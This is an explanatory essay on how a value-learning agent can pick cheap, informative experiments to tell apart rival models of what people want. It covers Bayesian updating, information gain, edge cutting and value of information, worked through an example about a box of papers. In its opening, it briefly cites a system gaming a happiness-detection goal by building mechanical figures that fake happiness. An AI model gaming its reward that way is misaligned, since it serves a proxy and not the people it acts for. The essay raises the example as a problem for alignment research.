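# Choosing low-cost experiments that discriminate between rival models of human values

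## What does it mean to test a model of human values?

A value learner is an artificial agent that acts for people without a full description of what they want. Its designers leave the goal open, and the agent infers it from what people say and do while it is already acting for them. Value learning responds to a known weakness of hand-written goals. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) discusses a system whose goal is to bring about positive human emotions, which a recogniser detects from faces, voices and posture. The easiest way for the system to score well is to build many mechanical figures that imitate happiness, and a rule against that shortcut leaves similar ones available.

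The agent learns a value model, which is a hypothesis about what a person or a group wants, precise enough to rank outcomes. "She likes a tidy house" is too vague to count, because it doesn't tell us whether she would give up her old letters to have one. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) represents a value as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome on encountering it, so people can have values about things they have never thought about. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, a value model is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or outcome. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) instead assigns the number to a whole trajectory, meaning everything a robot does from the start of a task to its end.

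Assigning one number to each outcome is a simplification, and some writers think it a bad one. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that the standard concept of preference does not suffice as a definition of human values. De Font-Reaulx objects that the numbers leave out reasons. They can record that a woman values a flu vaccination and that she values being free of flu, but not that she wants the vaccination in order to avoid flu. An agent that saw her get the injection and marked "vaccinated" as rewarding in itself could not infer her attitude to flu. Testing still needs numbers for its calculations, and the simplification does little harm as long as the outcomes being compared are few and concrete.

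It makes sense to hold several value models at once mainly because the evidence seldom rules out all but one. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, a man takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Other values never show in behaviour. Most people would hate to find a scorpion in the bedroom but have never had occasion to demonstrate it. Soares retells an old machine learning parable in which a classifier was trained to tell photographs of woods with a hidden tank from photographs of empty woods, and did well until it was given new pictures. The tank pictures had been taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny one, so the classifier had learned to detect brightness instead of tanks, and either rule fitted every picture in the training set. Soares expects the same mistake in value learning, where it may be dangerous and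 hard to notice.

The usual remedy is to assign probabilities to the candidates and update them as information comes in. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes value learning in these terms and notes that it differs from learning ordinary facts because the agent is selecting its own future values. A mistake therefore changes what the agent tries to bring about. The number of candidates varies enormously between studies. Much of the experimental work uses assistance games, in which a person and a machine pursue a shared reward function that only the person knows. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), a few earlier studies used about ten possible reward functions or fewer, while its own building environment allows roughly 10⁴⁰⁰.

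### A box of papers

Suppose a homeowner has an assistant clear out a spare room. The room contains a box of papers, and the owner has left no instructions about them. The assistant considers three value models. Under T, the papers are clutter and the owner wants them gone. Under R, they are records that the owner needs. Under P, they are private and the owner wants them destroyed unread. Before learning anything more, the assistant gives T a probability of 0.6, R 0.3 and P 0.1. These starting probabilities are the prior, and the probabilities after a result has come in are the posterior.

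The assistant can shred the papers unread, file them by subject, which requires reading them, or leave the box alone. Under each model, each action has a utility, which is a number for how good its outcome is. The last column shows the sum of each action's utilities, weighted by the prior probability of each model.

| Action | T, clutter (0.6) | R, records (0.3) | P, private (0.1) | Expected utility |
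|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shred unread | +10 | −100 | +10 | −23 |
| File by subject | +2 | +10 | −60 | −1.8 |
| Leave boxed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For shredding the sum is 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = −23, and for filing it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = −1.8, so leaving the box is best. An assistant that adopted its most probable model, T, would have shredded the papers. Shredding is also best under P, and T and P together have a probability of 70%, but the possible loss of the records outweighs this. Shredding becomes better than leaving the box only when the probability of R falls below 1 in 11.

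The figures are invented, and putting them in one table assumes that a loss under R and a gain under T can be measured on the same scale. Still, the table shows why the assistant might want to know more. Under each of the three models some action is worth +10, but the assistant settles for a value of 0 because it doesn't know which model is right.

### Experiments and answer models

An experiment here is anything an agent does partly to learn which value model is right. The assistant can make a query, which puts a question or a choice to a person, such as "Do you still need anything in this box?" It can arrange an observation, for instance by putting the box next to the recycling bin in the hall and noting whether the owner carries it back upstairs. Or it can act and watch the response, for instance by throwing out the yellowed newspaper on top and seeing whether the owner objects.

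Acting and waiting for a correction can be a sensible way to learn. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on top of a language model that compares asking first with acting and letting the user object. They found that asking often adds nothing when corrections take little effort. People also give evidence without being asked. Jeon and colleagues count pushing a robot away or switching it off as evidence, and even a row of shoes in a hallway, since someone must have taken the trouble to line them up. They treat each of these as a choice among options. A person who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that the person preferred it to stop.

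That inference needs an extra assumption, because what reaches the agent is a word or a gesture, never the value behind it. The assumed link between what a person values and what the person says or does, errors included, is the answer model. A common one, which Jeon and colleagues use throughout, has people choose better options more often without always choosing the best:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

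The parameter β represents how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options differ in reward by 1, the person picks the better one 90% of the time when β is 2.2 and about 62% of the time when β is 0.5. When β is 0, the choice is random and carries no information. The formula also needs the right list of options the person was choosing between. If the owner never noticed that the box was beside the recycling bin, leaving it there was not a choice.

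Rival answer models differ from rival value models, but the two are easy to confuse because either can explain a surprising result. Suppose the owner answers "No, nothing I need." T explains this, but so does R if the owner has forgotten that the tax records went into that box, and so does P if the owner would rather not discuss it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a similar ambiguity affects all behaviour. It splits a person into a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and picks the worst option at every step. Even complete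 knowledge of the person's behaviour can't distinguish these two accounts, and preferring the simpler one doesn't help, since the reversed account is about as simple as the sensible one.

Nobody seriously suspects that the owner of the box wants the reverse of everything they say, but that confidence comes from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner must start from some "normative assumptions" about how people plan or what they want. In an assistance game, this assumption is part of the human policy, the rule the person is assumed to follow when acting on a given goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that a robot's belief update depends on that whole rule as well as on the action it sees, because the rule determines how likely the action was under each goal. As a useful precaution, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave their assistant a model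 of the user that differed from the simulated user in the tests, so its answer model was not correct by construction.

### What happens to a model that fails a test

Bayes' rule puts the pieces together. It multiplies each model's prior by the probability of the observed answer under that model, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With P left aside for a moment, T and R stand at 0.6 to 0.3, or two thirds and one third, and the rule reads

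P(R | answer) = P(answer | R) × P(R) / [P(answer | T) × P(T) + P(answer | R) × P(R)]

The assistant asks whether the owner needs anything in the box, and the owner says no. Suppose the answer model gives a "no" a probability of 0.9 if the papers are clutter (T) and 0.2 if they are records (R), since the owner may have forgotten them. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 for T and 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.067 for R, so the probability of T rises to 0.9 and that of R falls to 0.1. The expected value of shredding is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, which is still worse than leaving the box. If the owner hardly ever forgets, and the probability of a "no" under R is only 0.02, the same answer lowers the probability of R to about 0.011 and raises the expected value of shredding to +8.8, so changing only the answer model reverses the decision.

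On Karl Popper's account, scientific theories entail predictions that observation might show to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* adds that after a failed prediction, scientists may drop the theory, revise it, or keep it and change an auxiliary hypothesis instead. The answer model is one such auxiliary hypothesis. When answers are noisy, a value model only makes some answers more likely than others, so a contrary answer lowers the model's probability without ruling it out. A single answer can strictly refute a value model only if people never err. Jeon and colleagues show that as β grows without limit, each choice becomes a hard constraint that rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better.

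Falsifying a value model can then only mean making it so improbable that it no longer affects any decision at hand. How improbable that is depends on the stakes. If losing records scores −100, R's probability is high enough to rule out the shredder until it falls to 1 in 11, but if the loss scores −10,000, that threshold drops to about 1 in 1,000.

Repeating a question provides less evidence than it seems to. The posterior after one answer becomes the prior for the next, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) expresses the result as a product, provided the outcomes are independent given the hypothesis and the experiment. A forgetful owner's answers don't meet this condition, because an owner who hears the same question twice will forget the same records both times. An assistant that gave the second "no" full weight would lower R to 0.024 and shred the box on what was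 really a single piece of evidence.

Dropping a model too early is worse than keeping it too long, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever evidence arrives later. Filbry and colleagues chose their error measure with this in mind. They note that an agent that assigns all its probability to one hypothesis after a single experiment will sometimes be right and beat an ideal reasoner, but over many runs it will also sometimes have ruled out the true one. They found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise stated beliefs during a conversation, and that the violations shrink drastically when the models can reason at length and run code.

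*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to human preferences. An assistant recommends one of three flights, sees which one the user prefers, and repeats this for five rounds. The user's weights on price, duration, stops and departure time stay hidden. A small language model with no special training agreed with the ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as expected by chance, one time in three. A version trained on that assistant's recommendations agreed 84% of the time, and one trained on users' true choices agreed 69% of the time. Making one of the user's choices random did not measurably hurt the two trained versions, but making three random did. Real people may be less consistent than these users, whose weights never changed and who always chose the best flight apart from the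 added noise.

### What a test costs

The costs of an experiment include the person's time, harm from the test itself, and harm from acting on a wrong conclusion. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking its operators about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and asks whether happy-looking people need brains only long after the operators have lost interest. The test itself does harm when, for example, the assistant reads a letter it should not have read. A wrong conclusion does harm later, as when the agent shreds the tax records because of a careless "no". Taking less of the person's time tends to increase the harm from wrong conclusions.

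Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize their assistant for the effort the user spends reading questions and writing answers, and for the nuisance of a wrong action. The user can set these penalties, and the assistant knows them in advance. That is reasonable for a line of text on a screen, but it does not work for the most obvious experiment with the box, lifting the lid and reading the top sheet. Under T, this takes a minute. Under R, it starts the filing. Under P, it is exactly what the owner wanted to prevent, and the assistant would discover that by doing it. Even a question can do harm, since an owner with something to hide may find it painful to be asked what the papers are. The harm a test does depends on the values in dispute, so the assistant cannot first work out how harmful its tests are and then use them to find out what the owner wants.

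In his 2023 essay *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, Roger Dearnaley argued that a value learner able to do scientific research must find low-cost, low-risk experiments to distinguish between rival hypotheses, and must estimate the cost of those experiments before it knows which hypothesis is right. He proposed making these estimates deliberately pessimistic, and expected capable value learners to research human preferences without being prompted.

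## Which experiments separate models that past choices cannot?

Two value models are confounded when they predict the same choices in every situation the data cover. More data of the same kind can't separate them, because by Bayes' rule each new choice leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. An assistant that began by thinking one model twice as likely as the other will still think so after a thousand such choices. To separate them, it needs a situation in which the two models predict different results.

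*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on this problem. In its opening example, an assistant watches a patient choose doctors. The patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment, even when that means a longer wait, and all of them happen to practise family medicine. The patient may want to make informed decisions or may just like family doctors. The choices fit both explanations equally well, but an assistant that adopts the second will steer the patient away from specialists who explain things properly. Offering the patient a choice between a specialist who takes time to explain the treatment and a family doctor who doesn't would show which explanation is right.

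The benchmark deliberately creates such coincidences and then reverses them. Each trial pairs a moral value with a surface feature. For example, an invented user might always prefer an option that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that is fair and uses informal language. The language model reads 5, 20 or 40 of these choices, then predicts what the user will choose when the features are swapped, so that the fair option is formal and the harmless one informal. The prediction follows the value if it is the harmless option and the surface feature if it is the formal one. Ashkinaze and colleagues took the values from two established lists, one of moral duties and one of basic human values, and had crowdworkers check that the surface features were shallow and that neither side of each pair was obviously better.

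Across nine models, predictions followed the value 30% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Rates for individual models ranged from 23% to 40%. The average barely changed with the number of examples, from 31% with the fewest to 30% with the most, as would be expected if the extra examples gave no information about which feature mattered. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

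These rates measure the models' starting assumptions more than their ability to learn, because within a trial the user's record fits the surface feature exactly as well as the value. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw rate. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, so current systems may behave differently. But any value learner has some starting assumption of this kind, and it decides the outcome when the data are confounded. The benchmark never lets the model ask the user about the swapped choice. A value learner that can ask questions could do so, and one answer from a consistent user would do more to distinguish the value from the surface feature than all 40 examples.

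### The same problem with gambles

Economists who study risk-taking have the same difficulty, and their theories are exact enough to show where it comes from. In expected utility theory, a person values a gamble by averaging the utility of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Weighted expected utility adds a second weight, so that some payoffs can count for more than their probability:

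V = sum of (p × w × u) / sum of (p × w)

Here p is a payoff's probability, u its utility and w its extra weight. If all the extra weights are equal, the formula reduces to expected utility.

A popular way to measure attitudes to risk is a list of ten choices due to Charles Holt and Susan Laury. As Ray (2015), in *Efficient Methods for Empirical Tests of Behavioural Economics Theories*, describes it, each choice is between the same two gambles, each with a high and a low payoff, and the probability of the high payoff rises by a tenth from one row to the next. One gamble is riskier, with a better high payoff and a worse low one. Expected utility predicts that a person will start with the safer gamble and switch once to the riskier one. So does weighted expected utility. If r is the odds of getting the high payoff, the riskier gamble is better whenever

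A × r² + B × r − C > 0

and A and C are positive whatever the extra weights are, so the expression changes sign only once as r rises. For anyone who follows weighted expected utility, there is therefore someone who follows plain expected utility and switches at the same row. Repeating the list won't tell them apart.

Two other choices can separate expected utility from weighted expected utility. In the first, a person chooses between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $45. In the second, the person chooses between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The second choice is the first with both chances of winning divided by four, so under expected utility the person must choose the same prize both times. Under weighted expected utility, the person can switch. For example, someone might assign utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 to $0, $30 and $45, and give winning nothing twice the weight of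 winning either prize. In the first choice, the certain $30 is worth 0.7 and the gamble 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2) = 0.67, so this person takes the $30. In the second, the values are 0.175 / 1.75 = 0.10 for the chance of $30 and 0.2 / 1.8 = 0.11 for the chance of $45, so the person chooses the chance of $45. Unless the person answered in error, this switch rules out expected utility. Choosing the same prize both times is consistent with both theories.

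### Who chooses the tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh worked out how much an agent that learns by watching a person gains by choosing the situations itself, rather than relying on whatever situations come up. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and any behaviour in a single task is compatible with infinitely many reward functions. Amin and colleagues therefore consider a series of tasks. In each one, the person maximises the sum of a known reward for the task, such as points for parking a car, and a hidden reward that applies in every task, such as one for courtesy towards pedestrians. The agent tries to learn the hidden reward.

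In Amin and colleagues' method, the agent chooses the tasks. It builds a simple world in which the person, starting from any state, can either stay there or move to a reference state worth 0. The agent adds a bonus, which can be negative, for staying in each state. If the person stays, the hidden value of that state plus the bonus must be at least 0, and if the person leaves, it can be at most 0. By adjusting the bonuses each time, the agent halves the range of possible values with every demonstration. Each demonstration shows what the person would do from every state, so the agent can search for all the hidden values at once. The number of demonstrations therefore grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the error allowed, and doesn't depend on the number of states. If hidden values lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations bring the error in each below 0.01.

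Suppose instead that the agent cannot choose its tasks and may face the worst possible sequence of them. The agent proposes what to do, and the person gives a demonstration only when the proposal falls short of the best by more than ε. The agent keeps track of a region that contains every hidden reward function still possible and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake lets it cut the region through the centre and discard one side. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes is at most of the order of d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown values. Their proof gives a limit of 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε), or about 1,570 mistakes for ten unknown values and an ε of 0.01. They also prove that any algorithm must make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case, so when the agent cannot choose its tasks, this minimum grows with each additional unknown value.

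An agent can also make few mistakes without knowing what the person values. If it faces the same task every day, it can copy the first demonstration and never err again, while learning nothing about the rest of the reward function. Amin and colleagues also study an intermediate case, in which the surroundings are fixed and the agent can change only the task reward. The agent can then identify the hidden reward only if the available options differ in every respect that the reward depends on. For example, if every option leaves the box of papers closed, an assistant can't learn from the owner's choices how the owner feels about having it opened.

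Two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task exactly when they differ by a constant added to every state's reward, and Amin and colleagues treat such a pair as the same answer.

The figure of seven demonstrations depends on generous assumptions. The person always acts optimally, which removes the ambiguity between values and planning that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The agent can also set up any task, and the bound covers only the number of demonstrations, not their effects on anyone who lives through them.

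### Expected information gain

When an agent can choose between experiments, it needs a way to compare how well they separate the models. The usual measure is expected information gain, which builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = − sum of p × log₂(p) over all the models

Entropy is 0 when one model is certain and 1 bit when two models are equally likely. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy now, minus the average entropy after the result:

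EIG = H(now) − sum over results of P(result) × H(after that result)

For the box of papers, the models T (clutter), R (records) and P (private) have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.30 bits. The assistant could run either of two experiments. In E1, it asks the owner, "Do you still need these?" Assuming for now that the owner answers without error, the answer is yes under R and no under T and P. In E2, it reads ten sheets and shows them to the owner, whose reaction distinguishes all three models.

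| Experiment | Result | Probability | Models left | Entropy left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1, ask | Yes | 0.3 | R | 0 |
| E1, ask | No | 0.7 | T (0.857), P (0.143) | 0.59 |
| E2, read and show | Reaction fits T | 0.6 | T | 0 |
| E2, read and show | Reaction fits R | 0.3 | R | 0 |
| E2, read and show | Reaction fits P | 0.1 | P | 0 |

E1 leaves an average of 0.7 × 0.59 = 0.41 bits of uncertainty, so its expected information gain is 1.30 − 0.41 = 0.88 bits (calculated before rounding). E2 leaves no uncertainty, so it gains the full 1.30 bits.

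A confounded experiment scores 0 on this measure. Once the owner has said no to E1, T and P predict the same answer if the assistant asks again, so repeating the question scores 0. The choices that a language model reads in the Deep Value Benchmark also score 0 for distinguishing the value from the surface feature, but the swapped choice would score 1 bit if the two accounts were equally likely.

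*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) writes the same quantity as the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew the right model. The second term measures noise in the answer. It is 0 for an owner who never errs, so E1's gain is the full uncertainty about an answer that is 30% likely to be yes and 70% likely to be no. Suppose instead that the owner is forgetful and says no 90% of the time under T and P and 20% of the time under R. The answer is about as hard to predict as before, at 0.89 bits, but 0.54 of those bits are noise, so the gain falls to 0.35 bits. An agent that picked the question with the least predictable answer could end up asking questions that people answer at random.

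Two simple questions can sometimes provide as much information as one intrusive experiment. If the owner says no to E1, the assistant could then ask, "Would it bother you if someone else read them?" Assuming the honest answer is yes under P and no under T, this provides the remaining 0.59 bits, and the assistant needs to ask it only 70% of the time. Together, the questions provide 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.59 = 1.30 bits, the same as reading the papers.

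Expected information gain has no term for harm, so it doesn't account for the fact that reading the papers would be a violation under P. It also has no term for what the agent will do with its knowledge. *Active Inference with People* (2026) calls maximising expected information gain a "purely epistemic objective", suitable for experiments that aim at knowledge instead of decisions. Value of information suits experiments that aim at decisions, because it measures how much an answer improves the agent's next decision.

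### Cutting the edges between classes

E2's additional 0.41 bits go entirely towards telling T from P. The assistant would shred the papers unread under either one, so for this decision the distinction is wasted. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, developed a method that ignores such distinctions, called equivalence class edge cutting, or EC². It works as follows:

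1. Sort the hypotheses into classes, so that hypotheses in the same class need no telling apart. They may lead to the same decision, or be versions of the same theory.
2. Draw an edge between every two hypotheses in different classes, and none within a class.
3. Give each edge a weight equal to the product of its two hypotheses' probabilities.
4. For each test and each possible result, find the edges that the result would cut. A result cuts an edge when it rules out the hypothesis at either end.
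5. Run the test that cuts the most weight on average per unit of cost, and remove whatever the result has ruled out.
6. Repeat until all the remaining hypotheses belong to one class.

For the box, T and P form one class and R the other. The edge between T and R weighs 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the edge between P and R weighs 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. E1 cuts both edges, a total weight of 0.21, whether the owner answers yes, which eliminates T and P, or no, which eliminates R. E2 also cuts 0.21, so the cheaper experiment is the better choice by this measure, although E2 provides nearly 50% more information than E1.

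The method handles wrong answers by treating each pattern of errors as a separate hypothesis. Ray gives the example of a theory that predicts the answers 0, 0, 0 to three tests. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the theory gets a "noisy copy" that predicts 1, 0, 0, with a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 times that of the theory. Other copies cover the other patterns of error. Every copy goes into the same class as its theory, because the agent needs to identify the right theory, not the wrong answers. A surprising answer then eliminates some copies but leaves others, so the theory survives.

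Simpler rules can waste many tests. Generalized binary search, for example, picks the test that eliminates the most probability on average. It works well when answers contain no errors and the goal is to identify the exact hypothesis, but it can take far more tests than necessary when only the hypothesis's class matters. In a version of an example from Golovin and colleagues, one sheet in a stack of 100 carries a signature, each sheet is equally likely to be the signed one, and the agent needs to know only whether the last sheet is signed. Turning over that sheet answers the question at once. Binary search rates all 100 sheets the same and may start from the top, which takes about 50 tests on average. Edge cutting turns over the last sheet first, because every edge has that sheet at one end.

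Information gain measured on the classes avoids that mistake but can undervalue tests that are informative only in combination. Suppose the owner wants two letters kept only if the same person wrote both, and each letter is equally likely to come from either of two people. Reading one signature leaves the chance of "keep" at one half, so neither signature has any expected information gain by itself, although the two together settle the question. A rule that looks one step ahead would therefore rank any test with even a slight expected gain above reading either signature. Edge cutting gives the first signature credit because the four possible combinations of writers form four equal edges between "keep" and "discard", and reading that signature cuts three of them. Golovin and colleagues prove that, in some cases with n hypotheses, choosing tests one step at a time by either class-based information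 gain or value of information costs on the order of n/log n times as much as the best plan.

Edge cutting also looks only one step ahead, but it comes with a guarantee. Finding the best plan is computationally intractable, and so is finding one that is always close to the best. What makes the one-step rule safe is a property called adaptive submodularity, which means that the expected benefit of a test can only shrink as other results come in. The proof works roughly like this. Suppose the best plan cuts all the remaining edges at an average cost of C. No test in that plan will become more useful later than it is now, so some test available now must cut at least 1/C of the remaining weight per unit of cost. The one-step rule picks a test at least that good, and the remaining weight therefore shrinks exponentially with the amount spent. Once less weight remains than the lightest edge had,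 no edges remain at all. Golovin and colleagues arrive at the bound

expected cost ≤ (2 × ln(1/p_min) + 1) × expected cost of the best plan

where p_min is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. Information gain on classes has no such guarantee because, as with the two letters, a test can become more useful after another one.

The bound loosens as p_min shrinks. At 1 in 1,000, which Ray thinks typical for comparing theories in social science, it allows up to 14.8 times the best cost. When answers can contain errors, however, p_min is the probability of the least likely noisy copy of a theory. If each of 30 answers has a 10% chance of being wrong, the copy with all 30 wrong has a probability below 10⁻³⁰, and the bound allows roughly 140 times the best cost, which is too loose to help plan a 30-question experiment. A noisy copy of one theory can also exactly match a copy of a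 different theory, and then no test separates them. Ray reports that in simulations with realistic error rates, the method picked the right theory about 90% of the time even after running every available test.

The better evidence for edge cutting is therefore its performance in trials. Golovin and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each followed one of four theories of risky choice and sometimes made mistakes. They used a fast approximation to edge cutting that picks the question expected to most increase the sum of the theories' squared probabilities. It identified the right theory significantly more often than information gain did, and information gain did better than random questions. Binary search, value of information and picking the question with the least predictable answer all did worse than random questions. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain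 did slightly better than the approximation.

### Six theories of risky choice

Ray and colleagues used the method in the laboratory and called it BROAD, for Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design. Participants chose between pairs of gambles, and the program used their choices to try to identify which of six theories each person followed.

| Theory | How a person values a gamble |
|---|---|
| Expected value | By the average payoff |
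| Constant relative risk aversion | By average utility, where an extra dollar matters less to someone richer |
| Prospect theory | By gains and losses from a starting point, with losses counting more and small probabilities exaggerated |
| Cumulative prospect theory | As in prospect theory, but the weight of a payoff depends on its rank among the others |
| Mean–variance–skewness | By the average, minus a penalty for spread, plus a bonus for a chance of an unusually high payoff |
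| Normalised mean–variance–skewness | As above, with measures of spread and skewness that don't balloon as payoffs grow |

Many pairs of gambles cannot separate the six theories. For example, all six predict that a person will prefer a 90% chance of $10 to a 10% chance of $10. A better test offers a 60% chance of winning $10 and a 40% chance of losing $10, against no gamble at all. The gamble's expected value is $2, so a person who follows expected value accepts. With the prospect theory parameters that Golovin and colleagues used, the possible gain is worth 4.6 and the possible loss −6.9, so a person who follows prospect theory declines. Other theories are harder to separate because they predict the same preferences for different reasons. Both versions of prospect theory predict a taste for long shots with a large prize because people exaggerate small probabilities, while the two mean–variance–skewness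 theories predict it because such gambles have high skewness. Ray notes that telling these explanations apart takes carefully chosen combinations of prize and probability. There are many thousands of possible pairs, so a program should search for suitable ones.

Adaptive submodularity also shortens the time a person waits for the next question. Since no test can become more useful later, the program ranks all the tests once and then rechecks only those near the top. If the best candidate's updated score still exceeds the old scores of the tests below it, none of them can now score higher. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) later tried a related algorithm on the same six theories, with about 16,000 pairs of gambles.

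Ray tested 57 people from the California Institute of Technology and the University of California, Los Angeles. Each received some money at the start and then made 30 choices, some of which involved possible losses. To give participants a reason to choose carefully, the experimenters played one randomly selected choice for real money at the end. After every choice, the program updated the probabilities of the six theories for that person and selected the next pair. Prospect theory described more participants than any other theory, followed by expected value. Constant relative risk aversion and the theories based on variance and skewness received little support. Ray, Golovin and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)*, conclude that 30 choices are enough to classify most people reliably under expected value or one of the two versions of prospect theory.

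An earlier pilot by Golovin and colleagues had a different result. It tested four theories on 11 people, again with 30 questions each. Expected value best described seven people, prospect theory two, and each of the other two theories one. The researchers attributed this to their participants' mathematical ability and said they needed a larger sample before drawing conclusions about the theories. The two studies differed in their participants, gambles and list of theories, so they are better evidence that a short adaptive test can tell individuals apart than of how common each type is.

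Adaptive questioning gives people a reason to lie that a fixed questionnaire does not. A participant who works out how the program reacts might choose against their own preferences early on to get more lucrative gambles later. Ray argues that this is infeasible in practice, and also tested for it by running two versions of the experiment, one of which encouraged manipulation. The versions had 27 and 30 participants, and the difference between their classifications was not statistically significant. Ray also expected manipulation to produce slower answers and an apparent type in the early rounds that doesn't match the final one, but found no sign of manipulation in the data. With so few people spread over six theories, only a large shift could have reached significance, so the result is stronger evidence against widespread manipulation than against manipulation by a few participants.

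These probabilities assume that one of the six theories on the list fits. If none does, choosing questions adaptively can do worse than choosing them at random, as *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) found for choices between risky options.

### Learning what a population prefers

A company or a government often wants to know what a whole population prefers. Fukuda and Inoue study this problem for a set of n products. By the population's "preference" they mean the probability that a respondent picks each product, θ₁ to θₙ. A question offers some of the products, and the chance that a respondent picks product i is

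P(i) = θᵢ / sum of θ over the products offered

A longer list of products can reveal more if people answer, but long lists are tiring and more people skip them. Fukuda and Inoue therefore multiply a question's expected information gain by the estimated chance of a reply, which they update for each list length as people answer or skip questions. Suppose a question with two products would gain 0.5 bits and 90% of people answer it, while one with ten products would gain 1 bit and 40% answer it. The short question is slightly better, with an expected gain of 0.45 bits against 0.40.

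Ten products give 1,013 possible questions that offer at least two of them, and 20 products give more than a million. Scoring them all before asking each question would take too long. Fukuda and Inoue sort the questions by length, divide them into blocks and score one question from each block. They then search mostly within the most promising block and occasionally in others.

They also prove a limit on how accurate the estimates can become, whichever questions the program picks. The average squared error is at least

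(n − 1)² / (4(n − 1)T/ε² + I)

where T is the number of questions, ε is the smallest probability that any product may have, and I measures how much the prior already says. For large T, this floor falls in proportion to 1/T, so halving it takes twice as many questions. Better questions can bring the error closer to the floor but can't make the floor itself fall any faster.

Their program leaves its estimates unchanged when someone doesn't reply, which amounts to assuming that silence is not evidence about preferences. That may be reasonable for a tedious list of products, but it would be wrong for the box of papers. An owner with something to hide is more likely to ignore the question, so silence should raise the probability of P.

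Aggregate answers can also fail to show whether people differ from one another or each person's choices vary. Suppose 60% of respondents pick the first of two products. Perhaps 60% of people always want it and the rest never do, or perhaps everyone wavers and picks it 60% of the time. If each person answers once, both accounts predict the same results however many people take part. The difference doesn't matter to a shop deciding how much to stock, but it does matter to an assistant that works for one of these people. To learn which account is right, the assistant would have to offer the same person the choice on several occasions.

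## When is an answer worth what it costs to get?

An answer is worth something to an agent only if it can change what the agent does. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing an action after the answer arrives, minus the expected utility of choosing one now. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, calculate the first of these quantities as

V(experiment) = sum over results of P(result) × expected utility of the best action given that result

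so the value of information is V(experiment) − V(no experiment).

For the box of papers, V(no experiment) is 0 because the assistant does best by leaving the box alone. In E1, it asks whether the owner still needs the papers, and the owner answers without error. The owner says yes with probability 0.3, and filing is then worth +10. If the owner says no, only T and P remain, and shredding is worth +10 under both. V(E1) is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 10, so the value of information is 10 − 0 = 10.

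### Why free information cannot hurt

If an experiment costs nothing, an ideal Bayesian agent never expects to do worse by running it. The proof is short:

1. Take the action that is best now. Its expected utility after each result, averaged over the results, equals its expected utility now, because posterior probabilities average out to the prior.
2. After each result, the agent can still take that action, so the best action available is at least as good.
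3. Averaging over the results gives V(experiment) ≥ V(no experiment).

The box illustrates the first step, which applies to any fixed action. Shredding is worth −100 after a yes and +10 after a no, so its expected value is 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 10 = −23, the same as before the question. The agent gains only because it can shred after a no and do something else after a yes. If the same action is best after every result, the experiment is worth 0.

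I. J. Good published this theorem in 1967, and Frank Ramsey had proved a special case four decades earlier. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list the assumptions it needs besides free information:

- The agent's choices do not alter the probabilities of the things it is uncertain about.
- The agent will later carry out the plan that it now considers best.
- Its prior is a proper probability distribution, which adds up to one even over infinitely many hypotheses.

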